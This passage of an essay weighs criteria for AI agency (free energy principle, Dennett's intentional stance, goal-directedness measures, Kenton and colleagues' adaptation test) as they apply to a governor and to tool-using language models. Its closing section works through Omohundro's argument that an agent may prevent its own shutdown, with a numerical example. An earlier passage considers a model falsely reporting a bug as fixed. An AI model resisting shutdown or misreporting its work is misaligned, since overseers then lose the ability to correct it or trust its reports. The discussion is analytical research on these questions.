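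Kulveit and his co-authors also made a bolder prediction, that closing the loop would lead models to change the world to fit their predictions purely because training minimises prediction error, without developers trying to make them more like agents. It is hard to see how ordinary training on text would do this. Suppose a model's answers make the web more repetitive. The web will then be easier for the next model to predict, but training adjusts that model's weights to fit the text in the same way whoever wrote it, and does not reward making the text predictable. An active inference agent is different because its programmer designs both its perception and its actions to reduce the same quantity. Today's tool-using models are not evidence for the prediction either, since developers worked to make them complete tasks.

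Their prediction about self-awareness is more plausible. They imagine a person whose only input is video from dozens of security cameras. The person could find themselves by looking for the right hair colour, but waving a hand would be quicker. A model whose input includes the effects of its own commands has the same advantage.

Friston discussed the question with Beni in an interview for Brains' *AI and Agency* series. Wolfgang Stegemann, a critic who commented on the interview, says Friston envisages artificial agents with curiosity and genuine agency. That would fit Beni and Friston's 2024 paper, which requires a model of what would happen if the system acted differently but doesn't require the system to be alive. The path-based paper is worded more cautiously, referring only to "apparent autonomy or agency".

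Stegemann objects that current systems, including language models, lack bodies, generative models of the world and values of their own. His claim about generative models is doubtful, because a language model is a generative model of text in the technical sense, and it can't predict the output of a command without capturing something about how the computer works. His point about values is better. Friston's theory uses preferences without explaining where they come from, so we can't use it to determine whether a trained model's preferences are its own or the programmer's.

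People who start from the free energy principle have reached opposite conclusions about whether artificial systems can be agents. *Agency in artificial systems* (Kara, 2025) argues that artificial systems which aren't alive can be genuine agents. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (Gardner and Baulin, 2025) reserves full agency for systems that produce themselves, which at present means organisms. It describes the "beliefs" and "goals" of a language model as interpretive glosses on operations with large arrays of numbers. But that argument would also rule out human goals, since one could equally call them a gloss on the chemistry of neurons. A gloss can still be useful if it predicts what the system will do.

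Macrine (2026) applies active inference to the users instead. Throughout human evolution, only living bodies that maintained themselves produced fluent and responsive speech, so she thinks people's brains infer an agent whenever they encounter such speech. Her hypothesis predicts that people will react this way to an AI system even when they firmly believe it has no mind. If she is right, the strong impression that a chatbot wants something is poor evidence that it does.

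### Why behaviour doesn't reveal goals

Suppose a prize lies to the left or the right, and an agent goes left four times as often as it goes right. Suppose also that its odds of going left equal the ratio of the payoffs it expects:

odds of left = (b × L) / ((1 − b) × R)

Here b is its belief that the prize is on the left, and L and R are what the prize is worth to it on the left and on the right. Odds of 4 to 1 follow from a belief of 0.8 if L and R are equal, from a belief of 0.5 if L is four times R, and from a belief of 0.2 if L is sixteen times R. For every belief between 0 and 1, some ratio of L to R gives the same behaviour.

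An experimenter can separate an agent's beliefs from its values by hiding the prize according to a fair coin toss that the agent watches. The agent's odds of going left should fall to 1 to 1 if it had gone left because of its beliefs, but stay at 4 to 1 if it had done so because of its values. This works only if the agent understands the toss and trusts the coin, so the experimenter has to assume something about its beliefs to discover its goals.

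The same ambiguity arises when a language model reports that it has fixed a bug when it hasn't. It may believe the report, or it may be aiming to report success whether or not the software works. Showing it the failing test before it reports would help distinguish between these two explanations.

We also don't know how strictly an agent acts on its values. If it chooses each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × value), we can infer from odds of 4 to 1 only that β times the difference in value is ln 4, or about 1.386. The same odds could come from a strong preference that the agent follows loosely or a mild one that it follows closely.

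Active inference makes beliefs and goals easier to confuse because it represents both as probabilities. In the governor's model, ψ₀ is both the angle the governor "expects" and the angle it "wants".

### What other criteria have to observe

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we are justified in treating something as an agent when doing so helps us predict it, an approach he called the intentional stance. Applying it requires a record of behaviour and a rival prediction that doesn't mention goals. An engineer who knows mechanics gains nothing by attributing goals to the governor. For a language model, the rival prediction would come from calculating the outputs from the weights. A computer does this whenever the model runs, but no person could do it by hand. Attributing goals is therefore very useful to people, but this means that whether a system is an agent depends partly on who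 is predicting it.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure of how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given goal with some degree of competence. For example, suppose a mouse goes towards a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction has an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always avoids it, because the measure doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from thwarting it unless one adds a sign.

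Calculating the score requires running other behaviours in the same environment, so a record of what the system did isn't enough. An observer must also choose which variables the goal might concern. If the set of possible goals is flexible enough, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, because the set includes the goal of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model with respect to the text it writes would reveal little. They also point out that if a system takes an instruction as part of its input, an observer has to include the instruction among the variables to see how goal-directed the system is.

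One of their experiments used a small grid with a cliff along its edge. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges, the score for the true goal fell, because more behaviours would reach it by accident. The score for a goal fitted by computer stayed high, because the best route led to the nearest goal squares and the behaviour therefore fitted a goal consisting of those squares alone. A fitted goal can thus predict behaviour very well and still be narrower than the real one, and the difference might show only when circumstances change.

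Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, look inside the system instead, and require a map from its internal states to beliefs about some hidden state. The beliefs must change according to Bayes' theorem as inputs arrive, and the outputs must be the best ones for a stated goal, given those beliefs. In their example, a machine stores one number between 0 and 1, which the map reads as the probability that a hidden state has the value 1. If the number is 0.5, an input of "1" changes it to 0.648, which is the Bayesian posterior for their decision problem. An input of "2" would change it from 0.5 to 0.12, and a second "2" would lower it to 0.105, below the point at which the machine's output switches.

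Applying this criterion requires knowing a system's complete internal dynamics but nothing about its surroundings. The system's beliefs can therefore be consistent but wrong. Friston's original versions ruled this out by deriving the system's model from its actual environment. But the criterion excludes approximate inference, so it probably excludes most interesting interpretations of brains and language models.

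Biehl and Virgo's definition also counts some uninteresting systems as agents. For any deterministic machine, we can invent a hidden state that is always a copy of the machine's own state, and a goal that gives one point whenever the output is the one the machine in fact gives in that state. The machine's "beliefs" are then always correct, and no other behaviour could score higher. A pocket calculator therefore counts as an agent, and so does a language model with its randomness switched off. Biehl and Virgo offer their definition as one example of how to define an agent, and it would need to restrict which goals count to exclude these cases. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) pursues the same programme but interprets only a system's observable behaviour, ignoring its internal state.

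In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently, and use experiments to identify them. In their example, a mouse on ice moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right finds it 70% of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts going left once it has had a chance to learn this. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, however well it stops the water, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

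The governor fails this test because, if someone reversed the linkage so that the valve opened as the balls rose, it would drive the engine faster and faster. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat connected to a heater that now cools. They add that its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. They treat most policies learned by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished policy doesn't.

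A language model with tools can differ from those policies. If the programmer tells it that "delete" now moves files to an archive, it may change its plan at once, with no change to its weights. An experimenter could swap the effects of two commands, tell the model or let it find out, and see whether it swaps them in its plans. This is a much better test of agency than looking for a boundary, and the results can vary by task, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are. Kenton and his co-authors analyse a learning system in which a "critic" rates possible actions and an "actor" follows the ratings. They find two agents with different goals in a detailed diagram of the system, but only one in a coarser diagram that they also consider accurate.

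*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, counts information about a system's surroundings as meaningful to the system if the system needs it to stay in existence. The test is to scramble the correlation between the system and its surroundings and see whether the system then survives for less time. A bacterium that loses track of where its food is will starve sooner, but a stone would last just as long. If we scrambled what a language model knows about the software it is fixing, it would do its job badly, but its computer would keep running.

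The table applies these criteria to the governor and to the language model.

| Criterion | What an observer needs | Governor | Language model with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strange particle (Friston and colleagues) | A division into four groups of states, and the noise in each | Agent, roughly | Depends on the labels and the random choice of tokens |
| Intentional stance (Dennett) | Behaviour, and a prediction that doesn't mention goals | Not an agent | Agent, for human observers |
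| Goal-directedness (MacDermott and colleagues) | Chosen variables, and trials of other behaviour | Directed at the engine's speed | Depends on the variables |
| Interpretation map (Biehl and Virgo) | Complete internal dynamics | Agent, for an invented goal | The same, if deterministic |
| Adaptation (Kenton and colleagues) | Changes to what actions do | Not an agent | Agent, if it adapts during a run |
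| Meaningful information (Kolchinsky and Wolpert) | Survival after scrambling | Some, if a racing engine would wreck itself | None for the computer's survival |

### Persisting and wanting to persist

An AI system can fit the free energy principle without wanting to keep itself going. The principle starts from things that persist, but persistence there is only a condition for counting as a thing, and a stone meets that condition without wanting anything.

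Researchers who worry about dangerous AI have a different argument for expecting self-preservation. Kenton and colleagues cite the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that capable agents with very different goals may all seek resources and try to stay in operation, because both help with almost any goal. Suppose an agent cares only about getting a fault mended. It has a 90% chance of mending the fault if it keeps running, and people have a 20% chance of mending it if they switch the agent off. If there is a 50% chance that they will switch it off and the agent does nothing to stop them, the fault has a 55% chance of being mended. Preventing the switch-off raises that chance to 90%, so the agent has a reason to prevent it.

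The reason depends on the circumstances. If a replacement would mend the fault 95% of the time, doing nothing gives a 92.5% chance, and the agent would do better still by asking to be replaced. A stone's persistence doesn't depend on any such calculation.

Friston defines a system's preferences by the path it usually follows. Most runs of a language model end when the task does, so ending counts among the model's preferences. If a model began to stop people from switching it off, this would count as a preference only once it had become usual, so we could not use the definition to anticipate it.

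Other methods can make a means look like an end. MacDermott and his co-authors prove that if a system's choices affect an outcome only through an intermediate variable, the system will look at least as directed at that variable as at the outcome. An agent whose choices tonight affect the software only through whether it is still running tomorrow will therefore look at least as directed at staying on as at fixing the fault. To find out which is its goal, an experimenter could offer it a better replacement and see whether it still resists being shut down.

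The two kinds of persistence can even require opposite actions. A model whose only goal concerned the fault might leave full notes for its replacement and then stop. Ending the run would serve that goal, but if we had drawn the boundary around the run, we would have been trying to explain how the run persists.
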